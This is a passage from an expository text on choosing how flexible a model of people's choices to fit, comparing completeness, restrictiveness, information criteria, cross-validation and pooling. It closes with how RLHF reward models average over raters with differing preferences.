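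Some of what looks like noise comes from information that the model leaves out. In a second experiment, 47 people learned about each gamble by clicking to sample its outcomes. Overall, their choices were about as inconsistent as those in the first experiment, with a kappa of 0.33. But on problems where the samples had favoured one option by almost the same amount both times, kappa was between 0.73 and 0.78. A model that records only the gambles would treat most of the reversals in people's choices as noise, but adding the samples each person saw could allow it to predict many of them.

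### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate a model's failings from the noise in people's choices by comparing the model both with a naive rule and with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) / (error of naive rule − lowest achievable error)

A model that predicts no better than the naive rule has a completeness of 0%, and one that captures everything predictable has 100%, however noisy people's answers are. Fudenberg and colleagues applied completeness to data from 179 Swiss students, who stated the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 gambles. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts a student's answer to a gamble from the average of other students' answers to it.

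The naive rule, which values each gamble at its expected value, had a squared error of 103.81 on answers held back from fitting. The error was 99.67 for EU, 67.38 for cumulative prospect theory and 65.58 for the lookup table. EU's completeness, its share of the lookup table's improvement over the naive rule, is therefore only 11%, while prospect theory's is 95%. Almost all of prospect theory's error comes from students giving different answers to the same gamble, so predicting much better would require information about each student.

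The lookup table, with 50 parameters, is the finest model possible for these gambles, and it predicted best. It had 8,906 answers to fit, or about 178 per gamble, far more than the ten choices per context that made the fine tea model fail. Fudenberg and colleagues chose large data sets so that overfitting wouldn't be a concern. But unlike EU and prospect theory, a lookup table can't predict anything about a gamble that isn't in it.

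Completeness measures how well a model could predict if its parameters were fitted to unlimited data, so prospect theory's 95% does not justify fitting it to one person's 50 answers. The score also depends on which questions the experimenters ask. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another in which one move was clearly better.

### Restrictiveness

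A model can also have high completeness just because it is flexible, and tests on invented data detect this. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, turn such a test into a score. They invent rules for valuing gambles with two prizes, requiring only that a gamble's value lie between its prizes and not fall when either prize or the chance of the larger one increases. For each rule, they divide the model's smallest possible error by the naive rule's error. The average of this ratio is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model can fit every invented rule and 1 if it never does better than the naive rule.

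One minus restrictiveness is the model's average completeness on the invented data, so its completeness on the two kinds of data can be compared directly. The figures below are for the 25 gambles with no losses. The parameter α sets the curvature of the utility function, while γ and η set how the model weights probabilities.

| Adjustable parameters | Completeness, real answers | Completeness, invented rules | Restrictiveness |
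|---|---|---|---|
| α (EU) | 18% | 19% | 0.81 |
| α, γ | 84% | 57% | 0.43 |
| γ, η | 91% | 51% | 0.49 |
| α, γ, η | 95% | 71% | 0.29 |

The full model's 95% is less impressive because the model would also capture 71% of the variation in answers from people who valued gambles at random within these limits. EU fits the real students' answers no better than it fits the random ones. The version with γ and η fits the real answers better than the version with α and γ, and the random answers less well, although both have two parameters.

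Restrictiveness depends on the invented rules as well as the model. When Fudenberg and colleagues changed the random distribution slightly, the full model's restrictiveness varied between 0.17 and 0.41, and for a set of gambles with three outcomes it was 0.50. An older measure, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, counts only the data sets a model fits exactly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that two models tie on Selten's measure if each allows half of all possible patterns, even if only one captures a real regularity.

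The 2020 paper did not present restrictiveness as a protection against overfitting, since the calculation of restrictiveness does not depend on how much real data the modeller has. But according to Fudenberg and colleagues, Ellis and Neff showed in 2026 that a version of restrictiveness for finite samples limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. This version is related to Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how closely a family of models can fit random noise.

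### Large data sets

Fine models are most likely to do well when they are fitted to experiments with very many participants. Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on their 2021 data, and Sifar and Srivastava report that leading models of this kind have nearly half the squared error of prospect theory. This is consistent with prospect theory being 95% complete, because the two figures describe different tasks. The 95% concerns individual students' valuations, where differences between students remain as error. The neural networks predicted the share of people who chose each option, and most of that noise cancels out in the share.

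Shubatt and Yang combined Peterson and colleagues' data with a smaller experiment, giving more than a million decisions on nearly 10,000 problems. They set 100% completeness at the predictive performance of a combination of existing models and a neural network. On this scale, expected utility reached 64% and prospect theory 71%, so with this much data a flexible machine-learned model predicts much better than either.

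However, a simpler model recovered most of the missing accuracy. Shubatt and Yang kept a simple formula for the value of a gamble but refined the description of the noise. In their model, how often a person chooses the better option depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options are, rather than on the difference alone.

One of their examples compares a gamble y, which pays $20 with a 20% chance and $3.20 otherwise, with two alternatives. The first, x, pays $27 with a 25% chance and $3 otherwise, and the second pays $9 for certain. Both alternatives are worth $9 on average and y is worth $6.56, so for someone who cares only about averages, the logistic rule implies equally frequent mistakes in the two comparisons. But x is better than y in nearly every respect, while the certain $9 has a higher minimum than y and a lower maximum. Shubatt and Yang measure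 dissimilarity by adding up the advantages and disadvantages without letting them cancel, which gives 2.74 for x and 6.84 for the certain $9. Dividing the $2.44 difference in average value by these figures gives ratios of 0.89 and 0.36, so the model implies more mistakes in the second comparison.

| Model of choices between gambles | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
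| EU, logistic noise | 2 | 64% | 0.56 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, logistic noise | 6 | 71% | 0.53 |
| Expected value, noise depends on dissimilarity | 2 | 81% | 0.60 |
| EU, noise depends on dissimilarity | 3 | 90% | 0.60 |

Expected value with two parameters for the noise captured more than prospect theory with six parameters, and it was also more restrictive. For choices between payments at different dates, the same refinement raised completeness to 99%, compared with 82% for hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience with the same number of parameters. These results support Hey and Orme's 1994 suggestion that researchers might do better to think about the noise than to look for more alternatives to expected utility.

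A finer model that predicts better on a large data set may still fail on other kinds of question. In another experiment, with 302 participants, Shubatt and Yang asked some people what sure amount would be as good as a gamble, the same method that produced the Swiss data. These people overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, as prospect theory implies. Others saw a sure amount and stated what chance of winning a larger prize would be equally good, and their answers showed the opposite pattern.

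Shubatt and Yang explain both patterns by arguing that people tend to answer near the middle of the list they are shown when they find a comparison hard. A modeller who fitted γ and η to the first group would therefore predict the second group's answers badly. The high completeness of prospect theory on the Swiss data may partly reflect how people fill in price lists.

Noise can also affect estimates of how much people care about others. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, had 300 participants choose between money for themselves and money for another person. One group, which saw each amount as a sum to work out, responded less to changes in the amounts and gave more often. A similar shift appeared when participants only had to say which of two numbers was larger, which suggests that much of the shift came from how people perceive numbers. In a model with an altruism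 parameter and ordinary logistic noise, the estimate of altruism could rise simply because the arithmetic was harder.

A data set can also be large but contain very little about each person. In Peterson and colleagues' data, three quarters of the participants answered at most 14 different problems, fewer than the 25 choices at which five-parameter RDEU did badly in Stahl's simulations. Shubatt and Yang measured completeness for a single model of everyone, and point out that this cannot measure how much people differ.

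## Methods for choosing how fine a model to fit

A modeller with 50 answers from one person can't wait for thousands more before finding out whether EU or RDEU will predict that person's choices better. Several methods estimate this from those 50, either by testing the models on answers left out of the fitting or by subtracting a penalty from each model's fit.

### Holdout tests and cross-validation

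In a holdout test, the modeller fits each model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, as Stahl did with Hey and Orme's first 100 questions. If the modeller fits to 50 of 100 answers, the score describes a model fitted to only 50, although the final model will presumably use all 100. Because finer models gain more from extra data, the test is biased toward coarse ones.

Cross-validation reduces the waste by rotating the holdout data. The modeller divides the answers into K parts, commonly ten, fits each candidate model to all but one part, and records the log-likelihood of the part left out. She repeats this until every part has been left out once, adds up each model's log-likelihoods, and refits the model with the highest total to all the answers.

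In the leave-one-out version, each part is a single observation. In the record of 60 drinks, there is a context in which the person had tea eight times out of ten. If one of the two coffees is left out, eight teas and one coffee remain, so the fine model gives the missing coffee a probability of 1/9. If a tea is left out instead, the model gives it a probability of 7/9. The logarithms of these probabilities over all 60 choices add up to −45.6 for the fine model and −41.4 for the coarse one, so the method correctly selects the coarse model. The method fails if a context contains exactly one coffee, because the fine model gives that coffee a probability of zero when it is left out. Adding 0.5 to every tea count and every coffee count avoids this.

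Arlot and Celisse (2009) point out in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that cross-validation assumes observations are independent draws from one source. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the split has to resemble the prediction the modeller wants to make. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, distinguish between new data on groups already in the sample and data on new groups. To forecast strangers' choices, the modeller should hold out whole people. Otherwise a model with separate parameters for each person scores better because it was fitted to other answers from the people it is tested on. To forecast the same people's later choices, she should hold out their last answers, since a random split would mix answers from before and after any change in taste.

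An analyst who wants to predict a new kind of choice should hold out a whole kind of choice when fitting her models. This can expose differences between models that a random split hides. Suppose she holds out every gamble that involves £20. A model with a separate utility for each prize then has no estimate for £20, so it can't predict those choices, whereas a one-parameter utility curve still can.

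### Akaike's criterion in small samples

Akaike's criterion, the log-likelihood minus k, needs only one fit per model. The penalty is too small when data are scarce, and the usual correction replaces k with

k + k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1)

Statisticians derived this formula for linear regression with normal noise, where k includes the noise variance. With two parameters and 25 observations, it gives a correction of 2.27, exactly the value needed in Kitagawa's simulations with normal data.

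For choices between gambles, the formula is only a rule of thumb, and its penalty is probably too small. With 50 choices, it raises the penalty for RDEU's two extra parameters from 2 units to 2.4. In Stahl's simulations of EU followers making 50 choices, those parameters did about six times as much harm as large-sample theory predicts.

### WAIC

Many modellers use Bayesian methods, which average predictions over a range of parameter settings instead of using the single best one. These methods weight each setting by its plausibility, given a prior distribution and the data. Counting parameters can then overstate a model's flexibility, because the prior limits how much some of them can vary to fit the data.

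The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which the statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2010, estimates how many parameters are effectively free. For each observed choice, the modeller calculates the log-probability under each parameter setting drawn from the posterior and takes the variance of these values. The sum of the variances is the effective number of parameters, which the modeller subtracts from the log-likelihood of the averaged predictions. According to Gelman and colleagues, a parameter counts as 1 if the data alone determine it, 0 if the prior alone does, and something in between if both contribute.

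With a uniform prior on the probabilities, the fine tea model has 5.5 effective parameters and a WAIC score of −43.9, on the same scale as the other scores here. The coarse model has 1.0 effective parameter and a score of −41.4.

In simulations reported in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) found that WAIC becomes unreliable if the variance for any one observation exceeds 0.4. In the tea record, the largest variance is 0.31, for the two coffees in the context with eight teas. A lone coffee among nine teas would have a variance of 0.56, so WAIC would be unreliable for the same kind of record that causes problems for leave-one-out without a prior.

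Vehtari and colleagues prefer leave-one-out cross-validation, which they approximate without refitting the model. They undo the influence of the left-out choice by weighting each setting of the model's parameters in inverse proportion to the probability it assigned to that choice. A few settings can get very large weights, so they smooth the largest fifth of the weights. If a diagnostic for the weights exceeds 0.7, they advise refitting without that choice, switching to K-fold cross-validation or using a model less sensitive to unusual observations.

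### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion subtracts (k/2) ln N from the log-likelihood. It is similar in form to Akaike's criterion, but its purpose is to approximate the logarithm of the average likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare model families. Gelman and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons because it doesn't estimate predictive accuracy.

The penalty per parameter exceeds Akaike's from eight observations upwards. It is 1.96 units at 50 observations and 4.5 at 8,000.

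The modeller also has to decide what N is. Fitting a separate model to each of 80 people, with 50 choices per person, uses 4,000 choices in total, but only 50 of them inform any one person's parameters, so 50 is the sensible value of N.

### The criteria applied to Hey and Orme's data

We calculated the following comparison from Stahl's fitted log-likelihoods for the first 50 choices of each of 80 people. Each total is the fitted log-likelihood minus 80 times the penalty for one person. The last column gives the log-likelihood the fitted models later achieved.

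| Model | Parameters per person | Akaike | Akaike, corrected | Bayesian | Next 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3 | −1,815.8 | −1,836.7 | −2,045 | −1,719.9 |
| RDEU, Quiggin's formula | 4 | −1,778.6 | −1,814.2 | −2,085 | −1,728.3 |
| RDEU, Tversky and Kahneman's formula | 4 | −1,758.5 | −1,794.1 | −2,064 | −1,844.3 |
| RDEU, two weighting parameters | 5 | −1,795.9 | −1,850.4 | −2,178 | −1,900.7 |

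Akaike's criterion, with or without the correction, selects Tversky and Kahneman's version, which came third on the holdout data. The Bayesian criterion selects EU, which predicted best. The criteria disagree because they penalize extra parameters differently. Tversky and Kahneman's version has 80 more parameters than EU and improves the fit by 137 units, or 1.72 units per extra parameter. That gain exceeds Akaike's penalty of 1 per parameter but not the Bayesian penalty of 1.96.

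The holdout data show how large the penalty per parameter should have been. Tversky and Kahneman's version was 137 units ahead of EU on the fitted choices but 124 behind on the next 50, a swing of 3.3 units per extra parameter. The swing was 1.6 for Quiggin's version and 2.3 for the one with two weighting parameters. No penalty that depends only on k and N could have been right for both four-parameter versions. The Bayesian criterion chose well here, but it also ranked Tversky and Kahneman's version above Quiggin's, which predicted much better. Its penalty of 1.96 units per parameter depends on the number of questions and doesn't take into account how changeable these people were.

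A high penalty per parameter isn't always best either. With 200 choices from Stahl's simulated RDEU followers, five-parameter RDEU predicted better than EU. Arlot and Celisse cite a 2005 proof by the statistician Yuhong Yang that no regression method can have both criteria's strengths. If a method is certain to find the true model in the long run when that model is among the candidates, its worst-case prediction error can't shrink at the fastest possible rate. The better criterion therefore depends on whether a simple model is exactly true or only close, which the modeller doesn't know.

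### Stahl's conditional rule

A modeller can choose a model separately for each person. Stahl also tested a rule that uses RDEU only for people whose answers it fits significantly better than EU at the 5% level. The log-likelihood has to improve by more than 1.92 units for one extra parameter, or 3.00 for two. With 50 choices and one extra parameter, this rule is almost the same as applying the Bayesian criterion to each person, but Stahl's threshold doesn't rise with the number of choices.

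The table shows the average change in log-likelihood over 30 new choices, compared with always using EU. The figures come from Stahl's simulations and give equal weight to people who follow EU and people who follow RDEU.

| Choices used for fitting | Always five-parameter RDEU | Rule, five-parameter RDEU | Rule, Tversky and Kahneman's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −15.97 | −5.05 | −2.12 |
| 50 | −2.18 | −1.19 | −0.24 |
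| 100 | −0.02 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| 200 | +0.42 | +0.48 | +0.35 |

The rule prevents much of the damage in small samples, but using EU for everyone is still better with 50 choices or fewer. Stahl writes that EU is also better on this measure between 50 and 200 choices, but the rule does better in his figures for 100.

On the real subjects' next 50 choices, the rule did better than the simulations suggest. It beat EU by 26 units with Quiggin's version and by 35 with Tversky and Kahneman's, but lost by 80 with the five-parameter version. When used for everyone, Tversky and Kahneman's version lost to EU by 124 units, so it lost 159 units on the people for whom its gain in fit was not significant and gained 35 on the rest. This is only one split of 80 people's answers, so the 35-unit gain could be partly luck.

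### Minimum description length

Minimum description length measures how much a model can fit instead of counting its parameters. Like the message-length method that Dowe and colleagues recommend, it treats each model as a code and selects the one that gives the shortest description of the data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents a version that doesn't require the modeller to encode the parameters separately.

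For each data set the experiment could have produced, the modeller finds the highest probability that any setting of the model gives it. She adds up these probabilities, and the logarithm of the sum is the model's complexity. She then subtracts the complexity from the log-likelihood of the actual data. If the model has no adjustable parameters, the probabilities sum to 1 and its complexity is zero. A flexible model can fit many data sets closely, so its complexity is higher.

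For ten choices between tea and coffee with one adjustable probability, the sum is 4.66 and the complexity is 1.54. The fine tea model has six such contexts, so its complexity is 9.2, compared with 2.3 for the coarse model of all 60 choices. The fine model scores −47.5 and the coarse model −42.7. The coarse model's lead of 4.8 is larger than under Akaike's criterion and smaller than under the Bayesian one. In large samples, complexity is approximately (k/2) ln(N/2π) plus a term for the shape and range of the parameters. Dropping everything that doesn't grow with N gives the Bayesian criterion.

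Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, shows how much the dropped term can matter. Simulated people stated the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 gambles. Some followed a form of expected utility (EU), and others followed Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which values money linearly and distorts probabilities. Both models had two parameters. EU's parameters both affect the curvature of utility, so they largely duplicate each other, and EU's complexity is 1.9, compared with 5.1 for the dual theory. When EU was true, Akaike's criterion and the Bayesian criterion each identified it 48% of the time, cross-validation 68% and minimum description length 99%. When the dual theory was true, every method identified it about 99% of the time.

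However, identifying the true model is a different task from predicting. In another of Cueva's simulations, the prizes were so similar that the curvature of utility hardly affected the answers, and cross-validation identified a true one-parameter EU model only 56% of the time. Cueva attributes this to the curvature being hard to estimate, which made EU's predictions vary with the noise while those of the false rival were steadier. If so, the false model may really have been the better predictor of similar answers, which is what cross-validation is meant to select.

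The choice of method affects how fine a model is selected. Cueva reanalysed the Swiss students' valuations of gambles, choosing a model for each of the 179 students. Using minimum description length, Cueva assigned 86 students to a model with one probability-weighting parameter and 15 to a version of prospect theory with four parameters. The corresponding numbers were 29 and 76 with Akaike's criterion, and 26 and 78 with cross-validation. Akaike's criterion and cross-validation gave similar results, which is some reason to prefer the finer models for forecasting more answers of the same kind.

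Minimum description length also requires arbitrary choices. Grünwald and Roos note that the sum is infinite for most models whose outcomes have no limit, including a simple normal distribution. The modeller then has to weight the parameter values, which brings back something like a prior. Cueva faced a similar problem because complexity becomes infinite if the estimated noise can shrink to zero. The students had chosen among 20 equally spaced amounts, so Cueva didn't let the noise fall below the precision of that scale.

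### Selten's measure of predictive success

Some models only allow or forbid patterns of choice, without giving them probabilities, so they have no log-likelihood to penalise. Selten's measure of predictive success scores such a model by its hit rate minus its area. The hit rate is the share of people whose choices the model allows, and the area is the share of all possible patterns that it allows. A model that allows every pattern has a hit rate and an area of 1, so it scores zero.

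Cueva uses data from an experiment by Topi Miettinen and colleagues to compare this measure with compression. In the experiment, 96 people played a prisoner's dilemma in turns. Each person stated an opening move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection, so there were eight possible plans. The compression gain is the percentage by which a model with logistic noise shortens the description of the data, compared with treating all eight plans as equally likely.

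| What the person cares about | Parameters, excluding noise | Plans allowed | Hit rate | Predictive success | Compression gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.010 | −5.5% |
| Other's payoff too (altruism) | 1 | 3 | 0.219 | −0.156 | −24.4% |
| What would happen if both acted alike (Homo moralis) | 1 | 3 | 0.552 | 0.177 | 10.7% |
| Avoiding unequal payoffs | 2 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.125 | −4.0% |
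| Other's payoff, more so when ahead | 2 | 4 | 0.562 | 0.062 | 0.2% |

Both measures favour Homo moralis. The last model allows one more plan but covers only one more person in the sample. The model of inequality aversion has a clearly positive predictive success, yet it gives a longer description of the data than random guessing does. Selten's measure also counts every miss equally, however close. One weakness of Cueva's comparison is that it assumes everyone expected others to cooperate at the rates found in this sample, so the models used some information from the data they were describing.

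Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) apply Selten's measure to models of two-stage choice in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*. They analyse data from knitters who chose from menus of dresses or ponchos, using the 82 and 167 people whose choices fitted no single ranking. In the shortlisting model, a person discards some options by one criterion and then chooses by another. In the limited-attention model, she has a stable ranking but overlooks some options. In a variant called overwhelming choice, she may overlook options because the menu is large. They estimate each model's area from 10,000 sets of random choices.

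For the dresses, limited attention came first with a score of 0.55, since it explained 91% of the people and 37% of the random sets. For the ponchos, it scored zero because it explained every person and every random set. The poncho experiment never offered three items at once, so the data placed no limits on the model's assumptions about attention in three-item menus. Overwhelming choice came first for the ponchos with a score of 0.41, since it explained 62% of the people and 21% of the random sets.

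Dividing the hit rate by the area, instead of subtracting the area, gives the strictest version of shortlisting the highest score in both experiments. It explained only 5% of the people in one experiment and 9% in the other, but it explained hardly any random sets. Selten rejected the ratio because it rewards a theory for allowing only the single most common pattern. A model that explains so few people would also be of little use to a forecaster.

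### Searching many models

All these methods become too optimistic when someone tries many models and reports only the best, as Annie Accommodator did with thirty one-parameter refinements of EU. If the person being modeled really follows EU, and the refinements' gains in fit are independent and follow large-sample theory, at least one refinement will pass Akaike's test more than 99% of the time, Stahl's significance test 79% of the time, and the Bayesian criterion with 50 choices 77% of the time.

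A model's holdout score is biased upward if the modeller used the holdout data to choose that model. If thirty equally good models have holdout scores with independent errors of the same size, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. The modeller has overfitted the choice of model to the holdout data, just as she might overfit a parameter to the fitting data. To get an unbiased score for the chosen model, she has to test it on answers she did not use in the search. With cross-validation, she has to repeat the whole search within each fitting set and then score the chosen model on the part she left out.

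Minimum description length can penalise the search directly. Grünwald and Roos add the length of the message needed to state which model the modeller chose. This length is the negative logarithm of a weight she assigns to that model in advance. If she gives EU half the weight and divides the rest equally among the thirty refinements, each refinement has to improve the fit by a further ln 30, or 3.4 units. With 50 choices, adding this to the Bayesian penalty reduces the chance of wrongly adopting a refinement from 77% to about 3%. The added penalty works only if she counts every model she was prepared to try, including those she abandoned early.

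## One model for everyone, for each group or for each person

Stahl fitted separate parameters to each of Hey and Orme's 80 subjects. Full pooling, the opposite extreme, fits one set of parameters to everybody. Fitting one set to each cluster of similar people falls in between. Partial pooling keeps a separate estimate for each person but pulls it toward the group average, more strongly when the person has given few answers. The same options exist for one person's contexts, where the coarse tea model pools them all and the fine one estimates each separately.

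### How far to pull an estimate

Let p be the true probability of tea in one context, and suppose these probabilities vary around a mean μ with variance v. The observed share of tea in n choices, x, differs from p by an error with variance s/n, where s is the noise variance of a single choice. Partial pooling combines the share and the mean:

estimate = wx + (1 − w)μ

A weight w of 1 gives separate estimation, and a weight of 0 gives full pooling. The estimate misses p by w(x − p) + (1 − w)(μ − p). The first part comes from noise and the second from the context's real difference from the average. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the average squared error over many contexts is

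w²s/n + (1 − w)²v

Raising w increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where ws/n = (1 − w)v, which gives

w = v/(v + s/n)

The best weight is therefore the fraction of the variance in the observed shares that comes from real differences between contexts. For the person who takes tea 70% of the time in half her contexts and 50% in the others, v is 0.01 and s is 0.23. The table assumes that the overall mean of 0.6 is known.

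| Choices per context | Weight on own data | Squared error, separate | Squared error, full pooling | Squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.230 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.0070 |
| 23 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.0023 | 0.010 | 0.0019 |

A context with eight teas in ten choices gets an estimate of 0.66. The modeller could get the same result by adding 23 imaginary choices to each context, 60% of them tea, because s/v is 23. If she has to estimate the mean from the same 60 choices, the error rises to 0.0138 for full pooling and about 0.0104 for partial pooling, so partial pooling is still more accurate.

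She also has to estimate v, by subtracting the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the observed shares. In the record of 7, 4, 6, 8, 5 and 6 teas, the shares have a variance of 0.020, and chance alone would produce about 0.024, so she estimates v as zero and pools fully, which is correct for that person. But six contexts are too few to estimate v well. If v is 0.01, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.02 with six contexts and 0.005 with eighty. The weight does not have to be exact, though, because with ten choices per context, any weight between 0 and 0.6 does better than both extremes.

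Partial pooling keeps all six probabilities but cuts each choice's influence on its own fitted share to 30% of what it was, which reduces the degrees of freedom from 6 to 1.8. Balcombe and Fraser (2025) point out in *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods* that parsimony depends on how freely a model's parameters can vary as well as on how many there are. A model with many parameters that stay close together can therefore predict better than one with a single parameter or many unrestricted ones.

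### Pooling people's attitudes to risk

Hierarchical estimation fits the group's average and spread at the same time as each person's parameters. Several quite different settings of cumulative prospect theory may fit one person's choices almost equally well. In *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Murphy and ten Brincke (2018) use the population's distribution to judge which of these settings is most plausible. They found that this made estimates of individual risk preferences significantly more reliable.

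Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) tested a Bayesian version on simulated choices in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*. It recovered the true parameters somewhat more accurately than separate estimation did. But the simulated people all had the same parameters, as Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) point out in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*. That makes v zero, which is the case most favourable to pooling.

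Scheibehenne and Pachur instead used real choices from 64 people, who each chose between 138 pairs of gambles in one session and 138 in another a week later. They fitted a seven-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory and a four-parameter alternative called TAX, which shifts weight between a gamble's better and worse outcomes. The table converts their results to the average log-likelihood per person in the second session, for models fitted to the first. Giving each option a probability of one half would score −95.7.

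| Parameters used for the prediction | Separate estimation | Hierarchical estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, the person's own | −74.5 | −70.5 |
| TAX, the person's own | −74.5 | −73.0 |
| TAX, the group's average | −104.5 | −75.5 |

Hierarchical estimation helped prospect theory more, perhaps because it has more parameters to restrain. The bottom row concerns a stranger, whose choices the modeller predicts from the group's average. Averaging 63 separate sets of estimates gave worse predictions than coin-tossing, because a few people's very high precision parameters raised the average and made the model overconfident. The hierarchical average scored −75.5, only one unit below each person's own separately fitted parameters, so 138 answers from a person added surprisingly little to what the group's answers already implied. (The hierarchical average had a small advantage, since its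 fitting data included the first-session choices of the person it was predicting.)

Hierarchical estimation of people's own parameters brought no improvement on another measure, the average probability a model gives to the choices people actually made. This measure barely penalizes overconfidence, because if people usually choose the higher-value option, raising the precision parameter improves the score even when a few confident mistakes sharply lower the log-likelihood. When Scheibehenne and Pachur kept only 14 of each person's first-session choices, hierarchical estimation of TAX did about 4% better on this measure too. The formula implies the same pattern, since the best weight on a person's own data approaches 1 as n grows, and pooling then changes little.

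Hierarchical estimation also had a drawback in TAX, where the correlation between people's precision parameters in the two sessions was 0.29, compared with 0.74 under separate estimation. Some people had extreme values both times, so their first estimates were not just luck, but the hierarchical model still pulled them strongly toward the average. Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute much of this to precision and the curvature of utility having similar effects on predicted choices, which leads the model to treat a real difference in one of them as noise. When they held precision fixed, the model pulled the curvature estimates toward the average far less.

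Adding more people doesn't solve that problem. Nilsson and colleagues found that, without suitable constraints, prospect theory can produce loss aversion without the parameter meant to represent it. For example, if a gain of £x is worth x^0.8 and a loss of £x counts as x^0.9, a loss of £100 weighs 1.6 times as much as an equal gain, even with the loss-aversion parameter at its neutral value of 1. A modeller could learn nothing about β in RDEU from the coin-toss question, even with eighty people's answers. The modeller needs better questions, or a constraint from theory or earlier studies.

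If the questions are informative enough, partial pooling can justify a more detailed formula as well as separate estimates for each person. Balcombe and Fraser used partial pooling to fit a value function with extra parameters for small payoffs, and allowed the amount of noise to differ between gambles with only gains, only losses, or both. The more flexible value function performed better than the standard one.

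### People far from the average

The formula minimises the average error over everyone, and a small minority contributes little to that average. Suppose 95% of people choose tea 60% of the time and 5% choose it 10% of the time. The mean is 0.575 and v is about 0.012, so with ten choices per person the best weight on a person's own data is 0.34. The squared errors are as follows.

| | Separate | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
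|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Minority | 0.009 | 0.226 | 0.100 |
| Everyone | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

Partial pooling is the best method overall, but it makes the minority's error eleven times as large as separate estimation does. Someone who chose tea one time in ten gets an estimate of 41%. A modeller who looked only at the overall score would miss this. To check for it, she can use half of each person's answers to identify people with unusual tastes, then score the model on those people's other answers. Using the same answers for both steps would mislead her, because some people look unusual only by luck.

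Clusters can protect a minority of this kind. If the modeller knows that the two types exist and how common they are, a person who chooses tea once in ten choices has a 93% chance of belonging to the minority, and the estimate falls to 14%. After only two choices, both coffee, the chance is 21%, so even the correct clusters leave most of the minority unidentified until its members have answered more questions. In practice the modeller must also discover the types from the data, and a cluster with very few members is hard to distinguish from a chance pattern.

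*Towards autonomous decision-making* (Peters and Ketter, 2013) combines clusters with partial pooling. In its model, each person's utility function is the sum of a cluster's function and a personal deviation. The model infers the clusters from people's choices instead of their demographics, and it gives each person a probability of belonging to each cluster. In one small illustration, a user with few recorded choices had a 62% chance of belonging to one cluster and a 38% chance of belonging to the other.

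Peters and Ketter tested the clustered model on 58 Americans who each made ten choices between pairs of Texan electricity tariffs. When fitted to fewer than three choices per person, separate models for each person predicted worse than random guessing. A single model for everyone initially did about as well as the clustered model, but its performance levelled off as the data grew because one utility function could not represent people with different preferences. From three or four choices per person, the clustered model was significantly better. Its accuracy was almost the same with two clusters as with five, but when data were very scarce, the number of clusters strongly affected how well the model's certainty distinguished its correct predictions from its mistakes. This matters because Peters and Ketter intend the model for software that makes purchases for its users and asks them for guidance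 when a prediction is uncertain.

### Averaging over people who rate AI outputs

Chatbot developers commonly pool their raters completely. They fit one reward model, a neural network that gives each output a score, to comparisons from many raters, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs with high scores. The standard fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, is the logistic choice rule with g set to 1. If 80% of raters' comparisons favour one response, the model scores it ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than the alternative. The difference is the same whether all the raters prefer that response but choose the other by mistake one time in five, or a fifth of them firmly prefer the alternative. In the second case, the disagreement isn't noise, because the same raters would choose the alternative again if asked.

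*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the reward model's inputs. In its example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from mostly high-income users, who prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit from the other content, while 20% gain 10 units from the grant information. The grant information is worth 2 units per user on average and the other content 0.8, but the reward model scores the other content higher because it wins 80% of comparisons. More comparisons from the same users would only make this ranking more certain. If users could report each response's value to them on a common scale, a regression on those reports would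 recover the averages of 2 and 0.8.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average probability of beating another. This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the model scores B higher. The paper also finds that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In this example, the 60% could put A on top by pretending to prefer C to B.

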